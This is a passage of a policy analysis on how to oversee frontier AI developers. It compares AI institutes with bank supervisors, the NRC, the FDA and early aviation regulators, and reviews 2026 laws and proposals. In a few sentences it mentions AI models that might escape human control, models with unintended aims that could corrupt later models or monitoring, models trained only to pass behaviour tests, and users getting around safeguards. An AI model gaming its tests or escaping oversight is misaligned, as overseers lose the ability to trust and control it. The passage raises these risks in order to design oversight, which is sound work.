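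The size of the acceleration is also uncertain. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports a main estimate of 1.9 times the old pace, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guesses that AI itself accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. The evaluators found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026).

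METR's work gives an idea of how much work such oversight takes. The assessment took eleven weeks and the equivalent of two and a half full-time people, or about six months of one person's work, to study one question at one company. If the pace of progress has doubled, those eleven weeks brought as much improvement as 22 weeks used to. At 1.4 times the old pace, they brought as much as 15. METR's separate review of Anthropic's claims about its models as of 15 July came out on 5 November, 16 weeks later. Evaluators can use AI to speed up their work too, as METR did for data analysis, but interviews and negotiations over what to publish are harder to speed up.

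The rapid pace of model releases seriously limits how well the history of nuclear and aviation regulation can predict how AI regulation will go. Nuclear and aviation regulators had decades to learn from designs that changed slowly, and AI regulators may not get the same chance. The pace is also a reason to borrow from agencies that monitor companies continuously when designing AI regulators.

### Models at work before their release

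Another weakness of a review at release is that a company's own staff may already have been using the model for weeks. In *If it's not safe for the public*, Brinton uses a METR chart that dates each internal model from when most Anthropic employees could use it. The chart dates an early version of Mythos Preview to late February. On 7 April, Anthropic unveiled Project Glasswing, its programme for giving outside organisations the model to find security flaws. Most of the company therefore had an early version about six weeks before those organisations had the model.

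Brinton calculates that between late February and late September, Anthropic's best internal model led its best public one by an average of about five points on the company's capability index. Epoch AI's similar index was rising by around 15 points a year before the recent acceleration. If the two scales are comparable, five points is about four months of progress at the old pace and two months at the new pace. The American framework's voluntary access period, up to 30 days before release, could easily begin after staff had started using a model in their work.

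Internal use matters because companies often use their models for AI research. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe how a model with aims its developer didn't intend might help build later models, update existing ones or monitor the company's security. A fault in one model could then spread to others before any customer had seen it. Thieves could also steal a model, or the methods behind it, while it was still internal.

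Drug regulation already addresses part of this problem. A company can't give an unapproved drug to people, even in a small trial, until it has filed its plans with the FDA and waited 30 days, during which the agency can stop the trial. The FDA is therefore a precedent for oversight well before sale, and a proposal that borrows only its final approval omits this earlier stage.

Brinton would close the gap by letting companies use only publicly released models for internal research and development. The rule is simple, and the public would at least see what the companies have. But a company whose model is good at breaking into computers would have to either release it to everyone or not use it for research. Glasswing was meant to give defenders a head start on flaws that attackers might find, which a company can't do with a model it has already released to the public. It would be better for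 officials to see the internal models and judge case by case, but that requires a different kind of regulator.

### How dedicated supervision would work

In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, the legal scholar Peter Wills proposes overseeing AI companies roughly as governments oversee banks. Wills defines supervision as strong powers to gather information, combined with discretion over how to act on it. Bennett's version, "dedicated continuous supervision", adds that each company should have its own team of officials watching it all year round.

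Supervision would begin with a law. Wills suggests one that prohibits certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless the company submits to supervision. Supervisors could then read its internal documents, observe meetings and interview employees at any level. Bennett's list of useful evidence includes logs of what models produce, the reasoning they write out before answering, and versions of them that don't refuse dangerous requests.

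Bennett thinks supervisors are unlikely to need a company's training algorithms, which are commercially sensitive. That may be a mistake, because the facts that explain an acceleration may be the ones companies most want to keep secret, judging by how much of METR's evidence Anthropic redacted.

With access settled, the agency would assign a team to each company. At the New York Fed, a senior officer heads the team and deals with the chief executive and the board. Other members follow the company's finances, its lines of business, or functions such as governance. Eisenbach and colleagues explain that they often ask several people the same question, because inconsistent answers can point to a problem. The teams used to spend about 90% of their hours inside the companies, but this had fallen to about 55% by 2014, as remote access improved and the New York Fed tried to make its analysts more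 independent. An AI team could also work mostly from its own offices. But Bennett proposes that it examine a model's weights at the company, so that there is no second copy to steal.

Most of the work would be routine. Bank supervisors receive daily, weekly, monthly and quarterly reports, far more than they can study closely, and look mainly for changes. In 2014, about 60% of staff time in the New York Fed's programme for the largest companies went on routine monitoring and miscellaneous tasks. Formal examinations of single companies took 13%, less formal investigations 11%, and reviews across several companies 16%. Automated screening can help where data come in a standard format. FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body that some people want to copy for AI, uses it to look for market manipulation in reports of securities trades. But such software is less likely to catch problems that the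 reports weren't designed to cover.

Deeper examinations follow when something looks wrong. Bennett would have supervisors first examine how a company identifies and manages its risks and then, for instance, try to reproduce a surprising safety result. The Federal Reserve works in much the same order. It holds each bank responsible for managing its own risks and checks whether the bank's methods are good enough.

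Finally, supervisors decide what to do. The New York Fed's options range from an informal observation to a public order to stop a practice. Wills would let AI supervisors begin by spreading good safety practices among companies. If serious risks emerged, the supervisors could delay a release, demand changes or, in an extreme case, revoke a licence.

### Why banks rather than reactors?

Bennett finds finance more instructive than nuclear power, even though a reactor accident looks more like the disasters people fear from AI. AI is closer to finance in two respects. The whole financial sector changes constantly, while nuclear danger is somewhat more concentrated in new plants and designs. Bank supervisors also mostly need documents, data and conversations, rather than the physical equipment that nuclear inspectors have to see.

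Ball and Ramakrishnan also compare banks with drugs. A failure in a bank's processes can make a safe financial product dangerous overnight, but a correctly made pill on a pharmacy shelf rarely becomes riskier because of what the manufacturer does later. An AI product can become less safe after release, as a bank's can, because the company can change the model or its safeguards at any time and users keep finding new ways around those safeguards.

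Dedicated supervision is expensive, so the small number of companies matters. Bennett says its full form exists only in nuclear power and finance, where accidents are very damaging and there are few enough companies to supervise. That is probably too strong, since federal meat inspectors are present throughout slaughter at just over a thousand American plants. Continuous oversight can cover a large industry if the inspection work is standard enough. Supervising frontier AI is not standard work, and it would need people with scarcer skills.

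In *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, Wills argues that a government should use supervision only where no other approach would achieve its aim and the aim matters more than the dangers of official discretion. Supervising internal models meets this condition because it is hard to write rules for their risks in advance. Supervising incident reporting or the security of model weights doesn't obviously meet it, since an ordinary rule could require both.

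### The bank with 31 open findings

Silicon Valley Bank is a hard test of this idea, because its supervisors saw much of the trouble coming. The bank had put a large share of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose. On 9 March 2023 depositors withdrew $42 billion, and they had asked for another $100 billion by the time regulators closed the bank the next day.

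The Federal Reserve's review, led by its vice chair Michael Barr, blamed both the bank's managers and its supervisors. The supervisors had 31 open findings against the bank, about three times the average for similar banks. In the summer of 2022 they started to prepare an enforcement agreement over its weaknesses, but they still hadn't finished it when the bank failed about seven months later. According to the review, officials had come under pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before acting.

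The law was little help to them. Tarullo (2026), a former Federal Reserve governor, points out that the banking agencies have said supervisory guidance is not legally binding but have not properly explained how supervision should fit with the rules. An official who is unsure how far the law will support a demand has a reason to wait for more evidence.

Silicon Valley Bank was too small for the programme that covers the largest banking groups, so its failure doesn't show that a team of 20 specialists would have missed the danger or tolerated it. Successes are hard to see because supervisors keep their work confidential and a bank that corrects a problem in time doesn't make the news. But the bank's failure weakens the claim that information and discretion are enough. OpenAI released two successors to GPT-5.3-Codex in eleven weeks, so if an AI supervisor spent seven months on an enforcement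 agreement, the company could already have replaced the models it covered.

A designer could limit the delay by setting deadlines. For example, if a company hadn't corrected a serious finding within 60 days, the supervisor would have to restrict what the company could do with the model or publish a reason for not doing so. Congress passed a similar law for banks in 1991, which requires regulators to act once a bank's capital falls below set levels. It didn't help with Silicon Valley Bank, because the bank's official capital was comfortably above those levels.

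Banks also get deposit insurance and emergency loans from the government in return for supervision, and in 2023 the government protected even the uninsured depositors of Silicon Valley Bank. *Risk, Discretion, and Bank Supervision*, by Conti-Brown and Vanatta, describes supervision as a way for government and banks to manage risk together, in which the government can't give up control of the risk that remains. AI companies have no deposit insurance to lose, so they have less reason to accept officials in their meetings. But the government has a similar interest in supervising them, because no company could pay for a catastrophe and the public would bear much of the cost.

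### Supervisors who grow too close

Discretion also makes supervision vulnerable to regulatory capture, where officials come to serve the companies they oversee. An official may hope for a well-paid job with the company, or may absorb its outlook after years alongside its staff. In 2009 the New York Fed asked David Beim, a finance professor, what had gone wrong before the financial crisis, and he found that its culture deferred too much to the banks. Wills thinks the danger is greatest where companies can pay far more than the government, as AI companies can.

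The New York Fed moves its supervisors between companies, normally after no more than five years, but the heads of its teams for the largest companies had stayed only about 2.3 years on average. Wills also suggests a waiting period before a supervisor may join a supervised company, peer review by other organisations, and examinations that compare several companies on one subject. These remedies would be weaker with only three to six AI companies. A supervisor would soon have worked with every company, and a long waiting period would rule out most jobs in the field, which would make supervisors harder to recruit.

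Secrecy makes capture difficult to detect. On 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic unveiled Glasswing, the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called in the heads of several large American banks. Notice & Comment, the blog of the Yale Journal on Regulation, reports that neither agency published any account of what officials had said. Privacy may have been sensible while banks still had flaws to repair, but it leaves outsiders unable to judge whether supervisors did their job. In METR's assessment of Anthropic, by contrast, the company could redact what it liked, but METR could tell the public that it had done so and whether the redactions mattered. An AI supervisor should have a bank examiner's right to see the evidence and should publish its main conclusions, as METR does.

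### Supervising without a capital ratio

Bank supervisors can base their debates on agreed measures, such as the ratio of a bank's capital to its risk-weighted assets, but AI has no equivalent. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that people are talking about auditing AI companies before the science can support it, because nobody has settled how to measure whether a powerful system might try to escape human control. A company can report good results on tests of its model's behaviour, but training may only have taught the model to do well on those tests.

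Bennett accepts that AI lacks such measures and argues that flexible supervision therefore suits it better than fixed rules. The argument holds for rules that set numerical limits, but supervisors need measures too. Without them, an official who wants to delay a release can only offer their own judgement against the company's, and the company usually has more data and better-paid experts.

An agreed measure can also mislead, as it did at Silicon Valley Bank. The bank's capital ratio looked healthy because the official calculation left out about $15 billion of losses, nearly as much as its entire equity, on bonds the bank said it would hold to maturity. When its own models showed too much exposure to interest rates, the bank changed their assumptions to make the exposure look smaller. Supervisors might have worried sooner if they had had no official ratio to reassure them.

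AI supervisors could still find many faults without measuring the overall risk. They could check whether a company had run the tests it promised, whether its monitoring covered internal models, and how long known weaknesses stayed open. A supervisor reading regular reports on safeguards might have noticed the eleven-month gap in Anthropic's classifiers earlier. These checks would catch carelessness, but they would be less likely to reveal a danger that the company had competently looked for and missed.

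### Regulating the company instead of the model

A government that supervises AI companies has to decide which ones to cover. The EU's AI Act sets its threshold by model, at 10^25 training operations, and a Californian bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 used 10^26. Ball and Ramakrishnan, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, would set the threshold by company. Their illustrative text covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the past year, or plans to in the current one.

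They argue that training compute is a poor guide to danger. Shortly after the Californian veto, OpenAI released o1, which gained much of its ability from reinforcement learning and from spending longer on each question. The smaller o1-mini outperformed many frontier models at mathematics and coding but almost certainly fell below the Californian threshold. Officials would also have to decide whether to count failed training runs, or the computing power used to generate a model's training data. A threshold based on dangerous behaviour would be worse, because it would reward companies for not looking for such behaviour.

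A company-based rule also avoids the need to define what counts as a new model. A developer could report at regular intervals on any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in everything it is training, storing or using, and report big decisions as they arise. It would gain nothing by calling a successor an update, whereas Boeing benefited from having the 737 MAX treated as a variant of an existing aircraft. The rule could also cover matters that no test of a model would reveal, such as how the company guards its research secrets or vets its staff.

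METR has taken the same approach without legal powers. Its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) describes plans to regularly assess each company as a whole for the risk of losing control of AI, and to combine the results into a public assessment of the industry.

A company could try to escape the threshold by splitting its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and bank regulators already know how to treat related companies as one, and that evasion would be conspicuous in such a small industry. They admit they have no very good answer to dangerous abilities spreading to cheaper models. A developer that spends $200 million might one day build something that helps people make biological weapons, and the rule would miss it. Ball and Ramakrishnan think the leading companies would still need separate oversight.

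Even when a developer is large enough to supervise, supervisors can't recall copies of a model once its weights are published. A review before the weights are published is therefore still worth having, however many weeks it takes.

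## Does the comparison fail where no licence is required?

No American, British or European law requires an AI company to get official approval before publishing a model. Critics see this as a basic flaw in the comparison with mature regulators. Much of an agency like the NRC exists to process applications, so they think it is a category mistake to compare its headcount with that of AISI, which approves nothing. Capito (2026), who chairs the Senate committee that oversees the NRC, called licensing "the purpose for which the Agency exists" in *Chairman Capito Opening Statement*.

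Defenders of the comparison reply that the absence of licensing work is the gap they want to measure. The NRC's staffing figures help show the limits of each argument.

### Where the NRC's staff work

In the NRC's *Congressional Budget Justification Fiscal Year 2027*, the agency asks for 2,606 full-time equivalent staff, about 300 fewer than it had been funded for in 2025. Adding up each kind of work across its programmes gives this breakdown:

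| Work | Staff (FTE) | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Licensing | 607 | 23% |
| Oversight (inspection and enforcement) | 561 | 22% |
| Research | 141 | 5% |
| Rulemaking | 63 | 2% |
| Responding to events | 57 | 2% |
| International, state and security work | 99 | 4% |
| Programme managers, support and training | 473 | 18% |
| Central administration and inspector general | 605 | 23% |

The budget gives no separate figure for enforcement.

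Managers and administrators also support the licensing staff, so the licensing headcount alone understates licensing's share of the agency. Without the two support rows, licensing accounts for 607 of 1,528 people, or 40%. Including the research and rulemaking that prepares the agency to license new reactor designs raises the share to 44%. If the NRC dropped all of this work and cut support staff in proportion, it would still have about 1,460 people.

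The objection therefore applies to less than half of the headcount. Oversight can also work without licences, because inspectors who check whether plants obey their licences can also enforce duties that a law imposes directly, as the European AI Office does.

An AI body is more fairly compared with the part of the NRC that does the most similar work. For AISI that part is research, since NRC researchers independently check how fuel, materials and safety systems behave. The whole NRC is about 26 times the size of AISI's technical staff of 100, but its research staff is only 1.4 times as large. The NRC plans to spend about $55 million on research. AISI's £66 million a year is worth more than that, although it also has to cover managers and offices. The objection therefore removes most of the gap for Britain. A large gap remains in the United States, where CAISI's $10 million is less than a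 fifth of the NRC's research spending.

The European AI Office's safety unit, with 40 people, is more comparable to the NRC's oversight staff of 561. But about 280 of those 561 inspect 95 power reactors, or roughly three people per reactor. The AI Office has more people than that for each leading AI company, though a company is bigger and less familiar to inspect than a reactor.

The budget also indicates how much staff time product approvals take. The NRC expects to use 15 staff for a year on one small reactor design, 14 on one combined construction and operating licence, and 49 on seven construction permits. The task-based estimate for testing AI models is about 13 person-years per model, similar to a year's work on a reactor application. Reactor reviews often take more than a year, so their total effort is greater. Still, approving ten AI models a year would probably not take 607 people.

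### When the missing job is the gap

Comparing the FDA of 1937 with the FDA of 1939 would have shown that the earlier agency lacked drug reviewers. The comparison wouldn't have been a category mistake, because the lack of any review allowed Massengill to sell its poisonous elixir.

Licensing staff should be counted in an argument that the public has less protection from a dangerous model than from a dangerous reactor, but not in an argument that AISI is too small for its present job. Anyone who calls the missing reviewers a shortfall must also argue that AI models ought to need approval, because a headcount can't show that.

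The objection has weakened somewhat in the United States since June, because the government has begun to decide which models may go on sale. If officials are approving models, it is fair to compare them with officials who approve other things. PYMNTS reports that Saif Khan, a technology adviser in the Biden administration, complained that there had been "no hiring of experts that you need to do this work".

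### The law in December 2026

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June, told officials to design a voluntary framework under which developers give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other "trusted partners". The government helps choose those partners, and the public release may come after they get access.

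The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects government systems, decides which models are covered. The decision rests on classified tests of how well a model can carry out cyberattacks. Under the order's wording, a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not be covered. CAISI's parent agency has only a consulting role, so CAISI's headcount leaves out some of the people who review models for the American government.

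The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing. Just Security, a law and policy site, argues that the order could not have done so, because a permit system must be authorised by a statute and the order cites none.

Ten days later the Commerce Department found another way to take models off the market, using export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone, presumably because it could not check each user's nationality, and restored them on 1 July. On 26 June OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. According to the Center for American Progress, Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had cleared a broad launch. Both companies considered the government's actions excessive, according to *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026),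 a Bloomberg report reprinted by Claims Journal.

In *The Many Open Questions*, an analysis for the legal publication Lawfare, Adam Conner (2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system. Conner, who also wrote the Center for American Progress article, accepts that no single step created one but thinks the steps together did. The administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework in August but had not published it by mid-October, so outsiders did not know which models it covered or whether a participating company could still share a model with a foreign government.

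People who disagree about AI policy have described the events in much the same way. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) says they confirm its author's earlier argument that the order would set up involuntary preapproval. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the system "the worst version" of licensing because it is arbitrary and acts after release.

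"Licensing in practice" fairly describes what happened to GPT-5.6, since OpenAI asked for permission, waited and got it. But OpenAI was complying with a request, so its case doesn't show what would happen to a company that refused. The system also lacks most of what makes licensing predictable. An applicant to the NRC can read the rules, expect a decision by a set date and challenge it in court, whereas export law exempts most of the Commerce Department's decisions from ordinary judicial review. The American government has used a mature regulator's strongest power without comparable procedures or staff.

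The European Union has done nearly the opposite. A company must notify the Commission within two weeks once a model meets the threshold for systemic risk, and must then test the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents, but it doesn't have to wait for permission to release it. The Commission can demand documents, fine companies, and tell them to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A published law therefore gives the AI Office some of a mature regulator's powers after a model is released, but the office can't veto the release.

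American states require less. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and to report serious incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report such incidents and sets up an office to oversee frontier developers inside the state's financial regulator. Neither law requires approval before release, so officials mostly read reports and decide whether to investigate.

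China comes closest to routine licensing. Since August 2023, companies whose public generative AI services could influence public opinion have had to pass a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. This is formally a filing, but in practice a service needs clearance before it opens to the public. By March 2025 the regulator had listed 346 services. The James Madison Institute, an American think tank that warns against pre-release vetting, says the Chinese government has a veto over AI products.

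China's assessment of AI services concentrates on what a service may say. Companies test the service against banks of questions on topics such as subversion, discrimination and privacy, and the rules do not cover models that a company uses only internally. China's experience shows that a state can clear hundreds of AI services before launch, but it is weak evidence that officials can judge whether a model might escape control or help with an attack.

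The legal difference between frontier AI and older industries is therefore shrinking, mainly in what governments can do once they are alarmed. It has shrunk much less in established procedure, where the EU has moved furthest. Recent American practice is thus a poor basis for predicting that the United States will create something like the Nuclear Regulatory Commission for AI. A president can drop an unpublished framework at any time, whereas only Congress can repeal the 1954 reactor licensing law.

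### The case for approval before release

Cole Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes a permanent system, modelled on the FDA and FAA, that would cover only the largest AI projects. A company would need approval before a large training run and again before releasing the model, and officials would monitor the model afterwards. The first approval would come before the company could use the model internally or a thief could steal it.

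One argument for licensing is that published weights are hard to recall. Another is that it makes the company prove its case. Neither the company nor the government can yet estimate the chance of a catastrophe well, so the outcome often depends on which of them has the burden of proof. When a model's safety is in doubt, it is held back if the company must show that it is safe enough, but goes on sale if the government must show that it is dangerous.

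Approval also changes who pays for the evidence. Companies run most drug trials, and FDA staff check the results. An approval body for AI could therefore need fewer testers than an institute that does all its own testing, though it would need more reviewers. Governments can also make licence holders pay for their regulator. The NRC, for example, expects to recover $756 million of its $892 million budget from fees.

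Salvador acknowledges several difficulties. Companies might release models without approval, officials would have to define when a model is ready, and experiments on models are not yet reliable. The system would also have to approve clearly safe models quickly. Congress could exempt the approver from some of the procedural laws that slow American agencies, but those laws also protect applicants from arbitrary decisions.

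Arbitrary decisions are a serious worry, because a government that can block a company's main product can demand favours in return for allowing its release. The Center for American Progress gives the example of an administration that secretly grants one party's national committee early access to a new model before an election, but not the other's. This could happen under the present secret framework, so the risk is partly an argument for replacing that framework with a law that has published criteria, deadlines and appeals. But the risk also counts against licensing in general, because courts may be too slow to help a company whose model will be out of date in months.

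American free-speech law could limit licensing too. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) says it is unclear whether model weights count as speech, but recommends that any licensing system include First Amendment protections. One precedent is *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), in which the Supreme Court held that film censors had to decide quickly and go to court themselves if they wanted to ban a film. An AI approver bound by the same rule would look less like the NRC, whose applicants cannot build until they have a licence.

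### What officials would do under other proposals

The agencies Khanna and Sunstein propose could be set up with or without prior approval. Four other 2026 proposals would give officials different jobs, so each needs a different comparison.

| Proposal | Officials' main work | Closest comparison |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FINRA-style watchdog | Test models within 30 days, and eventually decide on release | AISI at first, the FDA later |
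| FRONTIER Act | License private auditors and check their work | Regulators of radio devices or company auditors |
| Standards board with auditors | Oversee who sits on the board | The SEC's role in accounting |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Persuade a court to block a model | Agencies that challenge mergers |

In July Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an AI body modelled on FINRA, which brokers fund and the SEC oversees, and Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing its own version. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, the body Hassabis proposed would test models for up to 30 days for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. Review would be voluntary at first but would later become a condition of selling in the United States.

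At that point it would be a licence, and the objection that AI bodies approve nothing would no longer apply. FINRA's headcount would be a poor guide for staffing an AI equivalent, since FINRA has about 4,000 employees for more than 3,000 firms. The Council on Foreign Relations article adds that no FINRA examination has ever produced information that was a national security asset, while tests of frontier models soon would. It also compares industry funding to that of the credit-rating agencies before 2008, which took fees from the companies whose securities they rated. It proposes using only non-industry money to write the safety standards and letting companies pay for shared testing equipment.

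The FRONTIER Act would leave more of the testing to private firms. The Commerce Department would license the auditors, not the models (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026). Companies would have to report critical safety incidents and could face fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. The bill was still in committee in September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act*.

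Its supporters at the Foundation for American Innovation argue that auditors would do rigorous work because the department could take away their licences. That threat only works if officials can recognise bad work, so the department would need people able to repeat some of the tests. Stein and colleagues used the oversight of radio devices, which private auditors also check, to estimate that fewer than 30 staff would be needed. That is probably too few for AI, because a badly checked radio rarely endangers anyone.

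An earlier draft of the bill gave CAISI this job and more money to do it. It authorised $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, plus fees, and let CAISI pay experts above the normal federal scale, according to the *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. At $250,000 a person, $100 million would cover 400 people, ten times as many as CAISI's present budget could. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on LessWrong, predicts that the office in the later bill will get less money and be unprepared for its work.

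In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (2026), Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, would give the federal government a smaller role. He argues that after the Supreme Court's June ruling on the president's power to dismiss officials, any new AI agency would answer to the White House. He proposes instead that an independent board write the safety standard and that auditors check whether each company has followed it.

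His model is international accounting. The profession's own bodies set up a standards committee in 1973. In 2001 its board became independent of the industry that paid for it. In 2009 securities regulators gained a veto over the board's membership but not over its rules. More than 140 jurisdictions now require its standards.

The history of American auditing is less encouraging. Accountants largely regulated themselves until 2001, when the energy company Enron collapsed despite clean audits. Congress then created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect auditors, and by 2024 it had about 900 staff. Auditing needed inspectors even though it had settled standards, which AI auditors would lack at the start. They could check that a company had followed its own procedures, but an equivalent board for AI would first have to decide which procedures make a model safe.

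Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published in October, would make officials act more like prosecutors. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal court to block a model. The model would have to pose a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. That risk would also have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. Outside evaluators would have to report an imminent risk to the department within 72 hours.

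*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) points out that, under Anthropic's draft bill, evaluators could certify themselves and the department could never set standards for them. A court deciding whether to block a model would owe no deference to the department or the evaluators, and would have to weigh how blocking it would harm the company and its users. Hashim credits the draft with better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on security and on AI that automates AI research. Anthropic has said it will rewrite the part that overrides state laws.

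The court requirement has a respectable precedent in American merger law, where competition agencies must also sue to stop a merger. But companies must notify the agencies of a large merger and normally wait 30 days, which gives officials time to prepare. Without a similar wait, the Commerce Department would need its evidence almost as soon as a model appeared.

A staff shortage would also do different damage where no licence is required. Drug companies accepted the FDA's fees in 1992 because a shortage of reviewers caused long waits. Under Anthropic's draft, a department with too few experts would struggle to prove its case, and the model would stay on sale, so companies would have no such reason to pay for more experts.

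## Are regulators in their first years a better comparison?

The American government has licensed private reactors for about seventy years, while AISI opened in November 2023. Its directors could fairly ask that AISI be compared with the older agencies as they were in their third year.

An agency needs time to recruit people, win budgets and learn what its job involves, so a mature regulator's headcount reflects its history as well as its industry. Comparing AI bodies with regulators in roughly their first ten years removes some of the effect of that history.

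It isn't obvious which year to count as a regulator's first, though. The Bureau of Chemistry, which later became the FDA, started in 1862 as a small division of the Department of Agriculture, but it had no general food and drug law to enforce until 1906. The AEC, the NRC's predecessor, dates from 1946 but began regulating private reactors only after the 1954 law. If we count from the law that gives an agency its regulatory powers, the European AI Office has been a regulator for four months, and AISI isn't one yet.

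AISI may therefore have more in common with the Bureau of Chemistry just before Congress passed the food and drug law. *The Formation and Early Work of the Drug Laboratory* (Swann 2005) describes how the bureau hired Lyman Kebler, a drug company's chief chemist, to run a new laboratory. Kebler started in March 1903 with little power over what anyone sold, and he spent much of his time checking whether the tests themselves worked. When several chemists analysed similar samples of aconite, a poisonous plant used as a drug, by the officially recommended method, their results varied by 51% from the average. Another method cut that to 10%. Kebler had been in the job for three years and three months when the law passed. AISI, which also spends much of its effort working out how to test, is now three years and one month old.

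### What the older agencies had

The FAA has published staff numbers for aviation regulation going back to 1927, when the regulator was the Aeronautics Branch of the Commerce Department. For nuclear power, the official history, *Controlling the Atom* (Mazuzan and Walker 1984), gives the number of AEC regulatory staff at a few dates. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which polices lenders, is a modern case. Ages in the table run from the law that gave each body its task, except that the CFPB's runs from its opening in July 2011 and AISI's from its founding.

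| Body | Date | Age | Staff or budget | Industry at the time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aeronautics Branch | June 1927 | 1 | 234 staff, $0.55m | about 9,000 airline passengers a year |
| Aeronautics Branch | June 1929 | 3 | 1,337 staff, $4.4m | about 170,000 passengers |
| Its successor | June 1936 | 10 | 2,133 staff, $5.9m | about 1 million passengers |
| AEC regulators | end of 1955 | 1 | 143 staff | at least two applications for power reactors |
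| AEC hazard reviewers only | about 1956 | 2 | 14 professionals | three power reactors with permits |
| AEC hazard reviewers only | 1960 | 6 | 15 professionals | first large private plants starting up |
| Bureau of Chemistry | 1907 | 1 | 28 inspectors | $75m a year spent on patent medicines, plus food |
| Bureau of Chemistry | 1908–09 | 3 | $0.83m | much the same |
| CFPB | 2012 | 1 | nearly 1,000 staff | more than 100 large banks, plus other lenders |
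| CFPB | 2014 | 3 | about 1,400 staff | much the same |
| CFPB | 2021 | 10 | about 1,600 staff | much the same |
| AISI | December 2026 | 3 | 100+ technical staff, £66m | three to ten frontier companies |

The rows count different things, and some of the totals mislead. Of the AEC's 143 people, 58 worked at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, on licences for radioactive isotopes, which hospitals used for treatment. The division also helped companies enter the industry, so some of the remaining 85 were promoting nuclear power. Its reactor hazards group began with one engineer, one physicist and two secretaries. Within a year the group had 14 professionals, and an AEC report from about that time mentions three construction permits for power reactors.

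The Bureau of Chemistry had at most about 210 chemists in 1911, its fifth year of regulating food and medicines. According to Swann, the whole federal government employed fewer than 300 chemists that year, and 70% of them worked for the Department of Agriculture, the bureau's parent department. The bureau's exact staffing can't be worked out from its budget. The appropriation act for its third year under the food law (U.S. Congress, 1908) lists 60 salaried posts, but the chief is the only chemist among them, and the rest are clerks, messengers, labourers and the like. The bureau paid its other chemists and its inspectors from a lump sum of $760,000, which also covered rent, equipment and research unrelated to the law.

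According to the National Library of Medicine, it chose its first 28 inspectors from more than 2,000 applicants. An AI body that struggles to hire because companies pay several times as much is in the opposite position.

### AISI and the Aeronautics Branch at three

The Aeronautics Branch in June 1929 is the best match for AISI today because its staff and budget are both known. The branch had 1,337 people, about 13 times AISI's technical staff of just over 100.

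Most of the branch's staff did work that has no counterpart at AISI. The 1926 law required the Commerce Department to set up airways and run their navigation aids, as well as to license pilots, certify aircraft and investigate accidents. By 1931 the branch's total staff included 808 part-time caretakers. FAA's *The First Federal Aviation Inspector* reports that the branch hired 15 inspectors in its first year and hoped to have 50 in its second. Total staff in those years was 234 and 821, so both figures are about 6% of the total. If that share held, the branch had about 80 inspectors in 1929.

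AISI's number should also be reduced, because many of its technical staff do research. In American aviation, a separate body did that work, the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics, NASA's forerunner. Its laboratory research began in 1920, according to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission. If half of AISI's technical staff test models, it has 50 testers to aviation's 80 inspectors. Half is a guess, but any plausible share gives a ratio far below 13 to 1.

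The budgets are closer still. The branch's annual budget of $4.36 million would be about $84 million at today's prices, roughly the same as AISI's £66 million. Much of the branch's money must have gone on the airways, whereas AISI can spend nearly all of its budget on understanding the technology. AISI also has priority access to public computing programmes worth more than £1.5 billion, which its budget doesn't include. But consumer prices are a poor guide to what experts cost. The branch's first inspector earned $5,000 a year, or about $96,000 today, and few leading AI researchers would work for that.

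The branch's 80 inspectors were responsible for thousands of aircraft and pilots, while AISI's testers deal with a handful of companies. But unlike the branch's inspectors, who could keep an aircraft out of interstate commerce, AISI can't keep a model off the market. For its age, AISI has ordinary funding, perhaps somewhat fewer inspectors than the branch had, and far less power. CAISI, which also dates from late 2023, looks small even for its age, since its $10 million is about an eighth of the branch's funding in real terms.

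The FAA's ancestor, the Aeronautics Branch, was about as well funded as AISI at the same age, so the FAA's 45,000 staff today don't by themselves show that AISI is far too small. AISI's lack of legal power is harder to excuse by its youth, because the Aeronautics Branch had its powers from the start.

### What the young agencies inherited

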